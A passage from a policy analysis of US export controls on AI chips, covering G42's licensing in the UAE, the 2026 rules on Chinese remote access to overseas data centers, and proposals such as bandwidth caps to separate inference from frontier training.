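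In April 2024, after G42 had removed its Huawei equipment, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company and took a seat on its board. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that Microsoft said a binding agreement with the American and Emirati governments backed the deal, and that the deal also let Microsoft audit how G42 used the technology. According to the news report on the spy agencies' warnings, Microsoft managed the chips sold under the 2024 terms and used them to train and develop models, while G42 could sell Microsoft services that ran on them.

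If that account is right, the US government had little need to measure training at an Emirati company. An American company ran the machines, presumably held the weights, and had a lot to lose from a breach.

G42 also wanted chips of its own. In May 2025 the two governments signed a framework for cooperation on AI. Under its preliminary terms the UAE could import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for G42, according to *American National Security for Sale*, a critical report by the Senate Banking Committee's Democratic minority. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* says this would give G42 vastly more computing power than the AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed.

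The first approvals under the framework, in October 2025, went only to American companies such as Oracle. G42 received approval on 19 November for 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. If each chip were only as fast as an H100, the fleet could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in 84 days at 40 percent of peak speed. The GB300 is considerably faster, so the run would take less time. G42 (2025) said the approval would speed up projects such as Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster it is building for OpenAI.

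### Published and reported terms

The Commerce Department made the November approval depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but gave few details. Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of making the requirements public. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* presents the May 2025 framework as a new global benchmark for securing AI models, chips and data. An auditor could not test G42 against that statement of purpose.

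Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), who criticize the later rule, write in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that the export licenses limited China's ability to use Emirati data centers remotely. This is the best evidence of such a limit. Semafor reported that everyone who enters or uses the data centers is screened, and that Chinese nationals may not work there. It described these as G42's own measures, built to "meet and exceed license conditions", so it is unclear which of them a license required.

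The US government does not appear to have published any limit on the size of the models that G42 or its customers may train, or on where the weights may go. The unenforced January 2025 condition would have barred approved operators from training frontier models in the UAE. The individual licenses may have contained a similar condition.

### The compliance system

G42 keeps its American chips in what it calls the Regulated Technology Environment. G42 says it developed this system in close coordination with the American and Emirati governments. It says the system includes physical and digital access controls, personnel screening, continuous logging, and the separation of controlled work from other work. According to Semafor, the data centers contain only Western hardware, and the computing equipment is physically separate from the cameras and cooling systems to make it harder for an attacker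 to reach the servers through a weakness in either.

G42 presumably does the screening, since it is the operator. Neither account describes the test a customer has to pass, including whether G42 traces ownership back to a parent company in China.

Semafor reported that G42 collects data on everything that happens inside the facilities, not only entry and access, and can watch for changes in computing load that suggest a customer is building a very large model. This could plausibly detect a customer that takes over most of a cluster for weeks, but it would work less well against one that spreads a training run over several accounts or providers. It also leaves G42 to police itself when it trains its own models.

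G42 has been vaguer about who may see the logs. In February 2026 it announced a "common operating picture", a system to show continuously where its American chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. It promised "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which could mean anything from a live data feed to a quarterly meeting. According to TNW, Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing that month that the system would let American policymakers confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in breach of US export rules. It is unclear which agency would check the system, whether it would see raw logs or G42's summaries, and what customers would learn about the checks. Emirati and foreign data laws may also limit what G42 can hand over.

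G42 also plans to track the use of its chips cryptographically, down to the level of "tokens". G42 does not define the word, but in AI a token is usually a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. If G42 means that, a reliable count would help an auditor estimate the operations used in training. The auditor would still need to know the size of the model and whether it was being trained or answering questions. Answering questions takes about a third as many operations per token as training.

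Researchers from CSIS, a Washington policy institute, toured a G42 data center for *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*. G42 and Microsoft representatives told them that its security matched typical American commercial standards, and the researchers found nothing to contradict this. They questioned whether commercial security would be enough against state-sponsored attackers in either the UAE or the United States. The Senate Democrats object that a company writing its own assurance standard can design it to win more chips rather than to keep chips from US adversaries.

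### The rule of July 2026

Until July 2026 the UAE was in Country Group D:4, one of the groups for which BIS enforced its chip license requirement. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved it to Group A:5, which contains close US partners. That move alone would have freed most buyers in the country from the requirement. BIS therefore wrote a special provision that kept it for the UAE, and then exempted the following recipients:

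- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies, contractors or grantees.
- G42 and Core42, until 6 April 2027.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

The government agencies and the American companies can also use Strategic Trade Authorization, a license exception that covers many other sensitive goods, including some military items. G42 and Core42 can get only the chips without a license. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, still needs licenses, but BIS said it intends to review applications involving MGX favorably. An Emirati hospital that wants to buy its own H100s also still needs a license. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* disputes some press coverage that described advanced computing hardware as license-free for the whole UAE.

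Other companies can ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which review ordinary license applications, have no stated role in this decision. BIS expects the whole rule to reduce the license applications it receives by about 50 a year, and values the paperwork saved at $950.

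The rule requires the final recipient and every end user to be on the list. A company that rents G42's chips over the internet probably does not count as an end user, given BIS's position on cloud computing. The rule does not cap the number of chips, limit training or set conditions on weights.

### Which duties survive

License conditions lapse once the buyer no longer needs a license, so the conditions on G42's 35,000 chips seem to have ended on 10 July 2026, even for chips that were already running. The conditions on India's Cray probably lapsed the same way, but only after computers that fast had become ordinary. In G42's case, only the buyer's legal status had changed, and the chips were still among the most powerful on the market.

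| Duty | Basis | Since 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep chips from blacklisted parties and barred military or weapons uses | General export law | Continues |
| Check the parties to each sale and keep records for five years | General export law | Continues |
| Get a license before passing chips to an unlisted company in the UAE | The July rule | Continues |
| Become a US company or apply again by 6 April 2027 | The approval of G42 and Core42 | New |
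| Allow Microsoft to audit use of the technology | The 2024 Microsoft deal | Probably continues |
| Show US officials how the clusters are used | G42's undertaking of February 2026 | Depends on G42's promise |
| Match investments at home with investments in US AI infrastructure | The May 2025 framework | Continues |
| Limit Chinese companies' remote access | Export licenses | Lapsed |
| Meet the security and reporting terms of November 2025 | Export license | Lapsed, unless another agreement repeats them |

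The first two duties fall heavily on exporters. Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) advises them to confirm that the recipient and all end users are on the list, and to keep fully checking sanctions, restricted parties and end uses. BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE, who can look for missing chips but has little ability to tell what the rest are computing.

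BIS partly closed the gap on remote access with its November 2026 license requirement for chips bound for data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. If this requirement counts as an end-use or end-user restriction, it also applies to G42, because approval under the July rule does not override such restrictions. The requirement does not restrict Emirati, American or other non-Chinese customers, or limit what G42 trains for itself.

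The expiry date in April 2027 gives Washington some influence over G42, which needs more chips for a planned five-gigawatt campus. If the approval lapses, G42 will need licenses again for new shipments, and BIS could attach new conditions to them. The July rule has no provision for reviving the old conditions on chips G42 already has.

### The dispute over what the United States gained

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presents the change as recognition of an ally. Its *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the country's status as a Major Defense Partner, its support for American military operations against Iran, and its commitment to preventing the diversion and misuse of American technology. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (Al Otaiba, 2026) makes the UAE's own case for the decision, pointing to cooperation under six American presidents. According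 to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026), Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, said the new status would strengthen AI security and called some of the commentary on it "inaccurate". G42 said it remained committed to "rigorous safeguards".

Leber and colleagues say the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments and no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia. They warn that G42 can now buy millions of chips without the earlier security conditions, that the United States has less authority to protect model weights in the Gulf, and that Israel, Saudi Arabia and others will ask for the same treatment. They acknowledge that the administration may hope to strengthen its influence with an important partner. BIS's announcement supports them on one point, since it says only that the UAE "reaffirmed" its existing investment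 commitments.

Some Democrats suspect a private motive for the rule. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it. The article also notes that MGX had used a digital currency from a Trump family company for a $2 billion investment. The Senate Democrats add that an entity associated with Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 percent of the Trump family company four days before Trump's inauguration. Helberg rejected the suggestion that this had won the UAE its chips, and said the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. According to TNW, nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

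The UAE's supporters can point to real safeguards, but G42 built most of them to obtain licenses, and the July rule requires none of them. G42 has a reason to maintain them while it waits for a decision on its status after April 2027, but it will have less reason to do so if it gets permanent access.

G42 may get that access by changing owners. TNW reports that Bloomberg learned in September 2026 that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. If one of the eight American companies on the list bought the stake, G42 would apparently gain access as its subsidiary, with no expiry date. Leber and colleagues expect American ownership to give Washington greater oversight of G42. American ownership could also make the company's logs easier to subpoena. But the July rule doesn't limit what the listed American companies train in the UAE, so G42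 could also train a model of any size there if one of them owned it.

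## Overseas data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could usually rent one abroad. If a Malaysian company bought the chips for its own data center and let engineers in Beijing log in, the Malaysian company was the buyer. BIS did not treat the rental as an export, so the engineers could train a model of any size and download the weights.

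Some Chinese developers came to depend on computing power rented overseas. Moonshot, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, rents the computing power it trains on and prioritizes overseas providers, according to a Reuters report cited in *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026).

### The training guidance of May 2025

On 13 May 2025, the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS also issued a policy statement on renting chips for training. BIS (2025) listed three activities that might require a license:

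- sending chips to a cloud provider, knowing that it will use them to train models for a company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau
- switching chips that a cloud provider already has to such training, which BIS treats as a transfer because the end use or end user changes
- supporting such training as a "U.S. person", for example under a contract or as an employee.

In each case the license requirement applied only if the party also knew that someone would use the model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A Thai operator needed no license to train a shopping chatbot for a Shanghai retailer, but it probably needed one to train a model for a missile design institute.

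The operator therefore had to know how a model would be used after it left the data center. A model that is good at chemistry can help a fertilizer company or a weapons laboratory, and the training looks the same in both cases. An operator following the guidance could catch a customer whose name revealed its purpose, but the guidance was of little use against a commercial developer that later supplied the army.

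BIS warned companies not to "self-blind", meaning to avoid learning facts that would trigger the license requirement. It also said it might put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support such uses, even if they had broken no rule. That threat probably mattered more to operators than the license requirement, since a listed data center company would struggle to buy American chips.

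### The rule of November 2026

Section 744.24 of the export regulations, in force since 19 November 2026, applies regardless of what the model is for. An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips or servers to a data center anywhere in the world if the exporter has "knowledge" that the data center will supply more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in an arms-embargoed country or Macau. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. Most of the affected customers are Chinese.

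| | Guidance of May 2025 | Rule of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's headquarters | Arms-embargoed country or Macau | The same, or ultimate parent there |
| Work covered | Training | Any, except commercial recommender systems |
| Purpose of the model | Weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence | Irrelevant |
| Minimum size | None | More than 12 million TPP |

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids learning the facts. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate whether anyone in the restricted countries owns or controls their customers, directly or indirectly. That duty is wider than the license requirement. If a Chinese fund owns a fifth of a Singaporean developer, the data center should find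 out about the stake, but the stake alone does not make the developer a Chinese company under the headquarters test.

The rule applies to exporters based on what they know at the time of the transaction, but it also covers later changes of use. If a Thai operator buys 2,000 H100s to serve local banks, loses those customers, and then offers the chips to a company in Hangzhou, the operator itself needs a license. A company that bought the chips secondhand would need one too because, as Morrison Foerster explains, the control applies whether or not the current holder took part in the original sale. A foreign server maker also cannot avoid the rule by building the chips into a larger machine in which American parts make up only a small share of the value.

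Data centers that were already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". BIS probably chose that penalty because an operator that continues an existing service isn't exporting or transferring anything.

BIS reviews applications case by case, so it could let an operator serve a Chinese customer under certain conditions, such as a limit on training, though section 744.24 itself contains no such limit.

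The same rule separately requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. This requirement applies regardless of who the data center's customers are. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports. An American cloud company that files them can take H100s to Johor without a license, but a Malaysian competitor cannot. Either company needs a license if it plans to supply more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

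### What 12 million TPP can do

In H100s, at 15,824 TPP each, the threshold is:

12,000,000 / 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

If a customer used all of them for one training run at 40 percent of peak speed, the run would proceed at this rate:

758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second

3.0 × 10^17 × 86,400 ≈ 2.59 × 10^22 operations per day

10^26 / (2.59 × 10^22) ≈ 3,860 days, or 10.6 years

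Even at peak speed, the run would take 4.2 years, or 2.1 years at 8-bit precision. Newer chips would not shorten it, because the threshold is measured in TPP, which already counts chip speed, so a data center at the threshold would have fewer of them.

In 90 days, a customer at the threshold could complete about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly 2 percent of a frontier training run. If BIS had wanted to prevent only frontier training, it could have set the threshold many times higher. The low threshold also restricts companies that mainly run finished models. A model with a trillion weights needs about 2 trillion operations per token. At 10 percent of peak speed, 758 H100s would produce about 37,500 tokens per second, enough to serve 750 people at once at 50 tokens per second each, but far less than a popular Chinese chatbot would need.

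### Checking customers instead of computations

The January 2025 condition on training allowed operators to serve almost anyone but restricted what they could train. The November 2026 rule restricts whom they serve and, with one exception, applies regardless of what the customer trains. BIS had moved in this direction in January 2026, when it asked exporters how buyers of H200s would screen their customers.

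An auditor checking the new rule would want the rental contracts, the customers' registration papers, records of who owns each customer, up to the ultimate parent company, and the number of chips each customer can use. The operator has much of this information before the first job runs. It is commercially sensitive because it shows who the customers are and how much they rent, but it includes none of their code, data or plans. To check a limit on training, the auditor would need months of records of the computation itself.

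This evidence is easier to get, but it matches the danger less closely. A Chinese hospital group that wants 1,000 H100s to analyze X-rays is over the threshold, though its work threatens nobody. A Swiss company with no Chinese owner can rent 100,000 H100s in Norway and train a model with 10^27 operations. The rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" Chinese companies, so it would apply if the Swiss company trained the model on behalf of one. But the Swiss company could train the model for itself and later publish the weights or sell them to a Chinese company. The sale would not need a license under ECCN 4E091, because that entry no longer exists.

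The exception covers commercial recommender systems, which choose the products an online shop displays or the videos an app plays next. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. A Chinese video company could therefore rent 20,000 H100s in Malaysia for recommendations without putting the data center over the threshold. The same chips could complete a frontier training run in about 146 days.

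To rely on the exception, an operator has to know what its customer is computing, which the rest of the rule does not require. Serving recommendations produces a continuous flow of small requests that rises and falls with the app's audience. One job that occupied most of the cluster for weeks would look suspicious, but the company also has to train its recommender, so the operator could not treat every long job as a breach. It would need to see what kind of model the customer was training or accept the customer's word.

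### Shell companies, resellers and linked sites

A customer-based rule works only if the operator can identify the real customer. Suppose the founders of a Beijing laboratory register a new company in Singapore, make it the parent of the Beijing business and move the chief executive's office there, but keep the engineers in Beijing. On paper, the headquarters and the ultimate parent are Singaporean. An operator that asks only for a registration certificate will accept the company, but one that asks where the staff work and where the money comes from is more likely to notice the problem. It would still have to decide whether the headquarters had really moved, and BIS might disagree.

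Megaspeed, a large buyer of Nvidia chips, shows that a company's nationality can be hard to determine from public sources. Stan calls it a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing on chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, calls it Chinese and cites reports of $12 billion in deals with Nvidia for chips, some of which may have gone to China.

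Resellers put more companies between the chips and the user. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) mentions a New York Times report that the company Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a Johor data center belonging to the Malaysian group YTL. In such an arrangement, the building's owner may know only how much space and electricity its tenant uses. The tenant knows its customer, but if that customer is also a reseller, the tenant may not know who ends up using the chips.

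The rule covers indirect access, so selling through a reseller does not make the service lawful. But each company's liability depends on what it knows, and each additional reseller makes it more plausible that the data center operator did not know who the final user was. BIS could reduce this problem by requiring every reseller to pass the final user's name up the chain to the operator. Resellers would object, since the operator could then approach their customers directly.

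An operator could also get around the threshold by splitting the work between sites. With 700 H100s in each of two buildings, it has about 11 million TPP in each and 22 million together. If a Chinese company rents both, the operator needs a license only if the buildings count as linked, and a digital connection can be enough to link them. Inspectors would therefore need to map the network as well as count the chips, and to make sure that nobody reconnected the buildings after the inspection.

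A customer could also rent from several unrelated operators. Eleven data centers just below the threshold could together perform 10^26 operations in about 351 days at 40 percent of peak speed. To train one model, though, they would have to exchange results constantly. That traffic would slow the run, perhaps badly, and would be evidence that the data centers were linked. Inference is much easier to divide, because each site can serve its own users with its own copy of the model.

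Each of the eleven operators could see only its own contract. Only an agency that collected all their customer lists could add up how much computing power one Chinese company was renting. Operators below the threshold don't need a license under section 744.24, so BIS would not receive their lists through licensing.

It is also unclear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer at a site or to all of them combined. BIS's introduction to the rule refers once to computing power supplied to "companies" and elsewhere to "an entity". Twenty unrelated Chinese start-ups with 40 H100s each would exceed the threshold together but be far below it individually. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest. This advice makes most sense if BIS counts those customers together.

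### The dispute over past deployments

In the rule, BIS also made claims about the legal status of data centers that were already serving Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "significant but contestable".

Operators have good arguments that renting out chips was lawful. BIS had twice said that cloud computing fell outside its regulations, and Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that American controls did not bar this kind of remote access before November 2026. BIS would not have needed its May 2025 guidance if every rental to a Chinese developer had already required a license. A year later, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed the license requirement for Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries, but said that bona fide data center operators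 whose activities were otherwise lawful could keep using their chips "until further notice".

The best counterargument is that some rentals may have been disguised sales. The license requirement that BIS confirmed dates from 2023 and covers chips that are "for" a company headquartered in China. If a Chinese company chose the chips, paid for them in advance and used all of them throughout their working life, an official could argue that they were for that company from the start. That argument would be harder to make about a start-up that rented 50 chips by the hour. Multi-year leases of whole clusters fall between these extremes, and the older guidance gives operators little help with them.

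This uncertainty could discourage operators from complying with the new rule. To apply for a license by February, an operator has to tell BIS which Chinese company it has been serving. It will hesitate to do so if BIS might treat the earlier service as a violation.

### Reactions and early effects

BIS (2026) presented the rule as bringing remote access into line with the controls on shipping chips. It also said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule written outside the agency.

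John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as an important step that closed loopholes China had exploited for years, according to the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, and that analysts warned closer scrutiny of AI chips could slow the industry's growth. The government still told data centers to comply with the US rules. It had a strong reason to do so, because BIS had threatened to impose import restrictions and new license requirements on countries that tolerate evasion, and to lower their status under US export rules.

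Data centers in Asia began looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times. The hourly price of renting an Nvidia B300, one of the company's newer chips, fell 7 percent, from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 in the second half of November. Lost Chinese demand may explain the fall, though a few weeks of prices is weak evidence.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* blamed the developers' difficulties on both the rule and American companies' efforts to stop distillation. People familiar with Moonshot told reporters that the company expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, and its next model, Kimi K4, may not appear until mid-2027. This forecast is close to the worst case, because Moonshot can still rent below the rule's threshold and its suppliers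 can apply for licenses.

Z.AI, another Chinese developer, was behind schedule before the new rule. It had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights, in November, but later hoped to finish it by the end of the year. One source attributed this delay partly to better American defenses against distillation, and said the new rule could delay the release further, to the first quarter of 2027 or later.

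These delays suggest that controls based on who the customer is can slow Chinese training even if no one measures that training, at least while the large operators obey. Companies are most likely to obey if they want more Nvidia chips and have other customers, while a small reseller with one Chinese client has less to lose by breaking the rules.

BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, but the requirements already apply because it issued an "interim final" rule without asking for comments first. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites to be key issues. Operators with existing Chinese customers can't wait for BIS to resolve these issues, because their deadline falls 29 days after comments close. BIS can take 90 days to decide on a license, so even an operator that applied on the day the rule took effect might not have a decision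 before the deadline.

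## Allowing inference abroad while restricting frontier training

The November 2026 rule limits how much computing power Chinese companies can rent, whether they train models or run them. In January 2025, BIS had tried to separate training from inference for most of the world. It let foreign data centers run advanced models for customers but kept the largest training runs in the United States and 18 allied countries. The training condition has no effect now, but its approach is still an obvious compromise for a government that wants to sell chips without spreading the ability to make frontier models. The approach works only if an outsider can tell training from inference, which has become harder since BIS wrote the condition.

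### What the January 2025 guidelines allowed

Besides renting out chips for inference, approved operators could sell access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers without getting the weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that these services "would only become prohibited if equivalent restrictions are put in place" for computing in the United States. This was a promise not to treat foreign customers worse than American ones, although BIS could have withdrawn it by writing a new rule.

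Outside the allied countries, the permission depended on the home country of the company that owned or ran the data center, as did the license exception for weights. A Malaysian operator running its own data center could therefore rent chips to customers who used open-weight models or smaller closed ones, but it could not host the best American models. In most countries, only foreign companies would have been able to run those models.

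The guidelines also required operators to monitor how fast data left through any interface that could reach the weights. If someone could extract the weights through it in six months or less, the operator had to restrict it to a narrow, reviewed API. For a model with a trillion parameters, stored in 2 bytes each, that meant any interface faster than about:

2 × 10^12 bytes / (182 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 127,000 bytes per second

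This is roughly 1 megabit per second, slower than most home internet connections, so nearly every large chatbot would have needed the reviewed kind of interface.

### The case for selling inference

The commercial argument is that demand for inference grows with the number of users and lasts as long as they use the models. Chipmakers and cloud companies can serve that demand abroad, using foreign land and electricity, and developers can earn revenue from their models without handing over the weights. If the US government blocked sales, some buyers would turn to Chinese chips and open-weight models.

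The offer is useful to diplomats because most importing countries lose little by it at first. Their hospitals and tax offices get the same models as American ones, and in return the countries give up training runs that few of their companies could afford. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that only a handful of organizations work at the frontier.

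The security argument for allowing inference but restricting frontier training is that the model's developer keeps control. A developer that serves its model through an API can watch for misuse, change the safeguards and cut off a customer, whereas a company that has trained its own frontier model can use it however it likes. But every foreign data center that serves a closed model holds a copy of the weights, so exporting inference gives thieves more places to try to steal them. The argument therefore depends on how well those sites protect the weights.

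### Importers who want to train their own models

A country that only runs foreign models must accept another country's choices about languages, training data and which requests a model refuses. It could also lose access in a political dispute. The January 2025 condition allowed a good deal of fine-tuning, which helps with languages and local knowledge, but fine-tuning a closed model requires the owner's cooperation.

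Some importers are already training large models. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pretraining a model with about a trillion parameters on shared public computers in the European Union. Engineers had considered this unfeasible. The model is a mixture of experts, so each piece of text passes through only some of its weights.

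Such a model can stay far below the 10^26 threshold. If 50 billion of its weights were active at a time and it trained on 15 trillion tokens, the count would be:

6 × 5 × 10^10 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 4.5 × 10^24 operations

That is less than 5 percent of the threshold, so the January 2025 condition would have allowed national models of this kind. The objection applies mainly to countries that want to compete with the leading American developers.

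Those countries had a legitimate complaint about the terms. BIS could have let their companies train frontier models on rented clusters in Germany or Japan, where it trusted the operators, but the condition barred operators from renting them capacity for that purpose anywhere. A restriction without such an option encourages buyers to look for other sources, as India did when it built its own supercomputer after the second Cray sale stalled.

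### Slow links between groups of chips

One way to allow inference while restricting frontier training is to limit the connections between chips. In conventional training, a developer divides the data among many groups of chips, each with a copy of the model. At every step, each group calculates an adjustment for every weight, and all the groups must combine their adjustments before the next step. During inference, a group that holds a whole model can answer users without communicating with the other groups, and it only receives and sends text.

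For a trillion-parameter model with 2 bytes per adjustment, each group sends 2 terabytes per step and receives as much. Over a link of 10 gigabits per second in each direction, that takes:

2 × 10^12 × 8 / 10^10 = 1,600 seconds, or about 27 minutes

A training run of 100,000 steps would spend 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or about five years, on communication alone. Serving the same model needs very little of the link's capacity of 1,250 megabytes per second. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each token takes 17 bits, so a million tokens per second come to about 2 megabytes per second, or a few megabytes per second if users send as much text as they receive.

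Producing a million tokens per second with this model would take about 20,000 H100s running at 10 percent of peak speed. At 40 percent of peak, the same chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 146 days if fast links connected them all. Counting the chips would not reveal such a run, so preventing it would depend on the slow links between them.

O'Gara and colleagues describe two designs. In a "fixed set", the manufacturer builds chips into a group that can communicate quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside. The chips check for unauthorized changes and stop working if they find any. This makes repairs awkward, because chips in large clusters fail regularly and the group has to accept the replacements. In an "adjustable cap", each chip has a cryptographic identity and checks other chips' identities before exchanging data with them. A regulator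 sets how many chips may connect and can change the number later.

It is unclear which equipment should enforce the limit. Management software can monitor the whole cluster, but the operator controls it and could tamper with it. A network switch or a single chip is easier to protect but can monitor only the devices connected to it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest encrypting everything that leaves a chip and limiting who gets the keys. The H100 already has encryption hardware for its connection to the server's main processor, but its faster links to other chips would probably need it too. An attacker might need to compromise only a few devices to carry the combined adjustments from one group of chips to another.

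Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose a simpler version that uses ordinary networking equipment, security cameras and visits by inspectors. They estimate that it could be ready in under two years. Their example is Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B on groups of 128 H100s. Each group would need to send and receive 131 gigabytes per second during conventional training, but only about 85 kilobytes per second of text to serve users, a 1.5-million-fold difference.

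One proposal is to cap each group of chips at 1 megabit per second in each direction, slightly more than it needs for serving. Loading the model at that speed would take about 75 days, so the operator would periodically open a faster connection, for example every 48 hours. Each group might also need a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, because a hidden device as fast as a 5G phone could carry enough data for some kinds of distributed training.

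Operators would lose some business under the cap. Images and video take far more data than text, so a group of chips that generated them would need an exemption and closer supervision. Regulators could also use smaller groups to restrict which models an operator serves. For example, eight H100s do not have enough memory to run Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits per weight.

A developer could also use pipeline parallelism, which places the model's first layers in one group and later layers in others. The groups then exchange intermediate results for each token, which are much larger than the token itself. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a 1-megabit link would carry results for only 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 with hundredfold compression, while Meta's run processed about 2.6 million per second. A 10-gigabit link would be much less of an obstacle. If each intermediate result had 16,384 numbers,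 as in Llama 3.1 405B, the link could carry results for about 38,000 tokens per second uncompressed, or 3.8 million with the same compression.

### Training with few exchanges

The five-year estimate assumes that the groups exchange adjustments after every step. In 2023 researchers introduced DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, in which each group trains its own copy of the model for many steps before contacting the others. The groups then average how far their weights have moved:

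average change = (1/M) × sum over all M groups of (weights at the last exchange − weights now)

An update rule applies this average to the shared model, and every group continues from the result. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the original experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. At that interval, a run of 100,000 steps on the 10-gigabit link needs 200 exchanges of 1,600 seconds each, or 3.7 days in total.

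Developers can also compress what they send. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, divided the changes into blocks of 4,096 and sent only 64 from each block, using 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position. The rest stayed in a local store and counted toward later exchanges. This works out to:

64 × (2 + 12) / 4,096 ≈ 0.22 bits per parameter

A trillion-parameter model would then send about 27 gigabytes per exchange instead of 2 terabytes. The table shows how long each group would spend sending its changes during 100,000 steps, without compression on a 10-gigabit link and with this compression on a 1-megabit link.

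| Steps between exchanges | 10 gigabits per second, uncompressed | 1 megabit per second, compressed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 years | 693 years |
| 30, as in Covenant-72B | 62 days | 23 years |
| 100, as in INTELLECT-1 | 19 days | 6.9 years |
| 500, as in the original DiLoCo tests | 3.7 days | 1.4 years |

A limit of 10 gigabits per second is therefore useless against current methods. The 1-megabit cap still makes training very slow at the intervals developers have used for larger models. The bottom row is more doubtful, because the 500-step test cited by Scher and Thiergart used a model with only 150 million parameters, and a later test on 1.1 billion parameters did worse at that interval. The last column also assumes a favorable case for the developer, in which a central server combines the changes and returns a result that is just as small.

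The occasional fast connection for loading models is a weak point in the cap. If data can flow both ways while it is open, the groups can exchange their changes to the model. With one opening every 48 hours, 200 exchanges take 400 days. An inspector could prevent these exchanges by allowing data only to enter the groups during each opening, which is all inference requires.

### The largest runs of 2025 and 2026

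Covenant-72B is the best-documented large training run over the ordinary internet. About 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens, according to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026). Lidin and colleagues compared it with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained conventionally on almost twice as much data. Covenant-72B scored higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects (67.1 percent against 65.6), and lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (80.6 percent against 84.3). The scores suggest that slow internet connections had a modest effect, but they cannot isolate it because the two models also differed in training data and methods.

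In Google's Decoupled DiLoCo method, groups of chips train without waiting for each other, and a central program combines whatever changes have arrived. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. In tests of the method, the average benchmark score was 64.1 percent, compared with 64.4 percent for conventional training. In a simulation of eight data centers, the method required 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth instead of 198.

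| Run | Parameters | Connection | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCoX, 2025 | 107 billion | 1 gigabit per second, simulated | 7.7 percent higher training loss |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Internet | Mixed results against LLaMA-2-70B |
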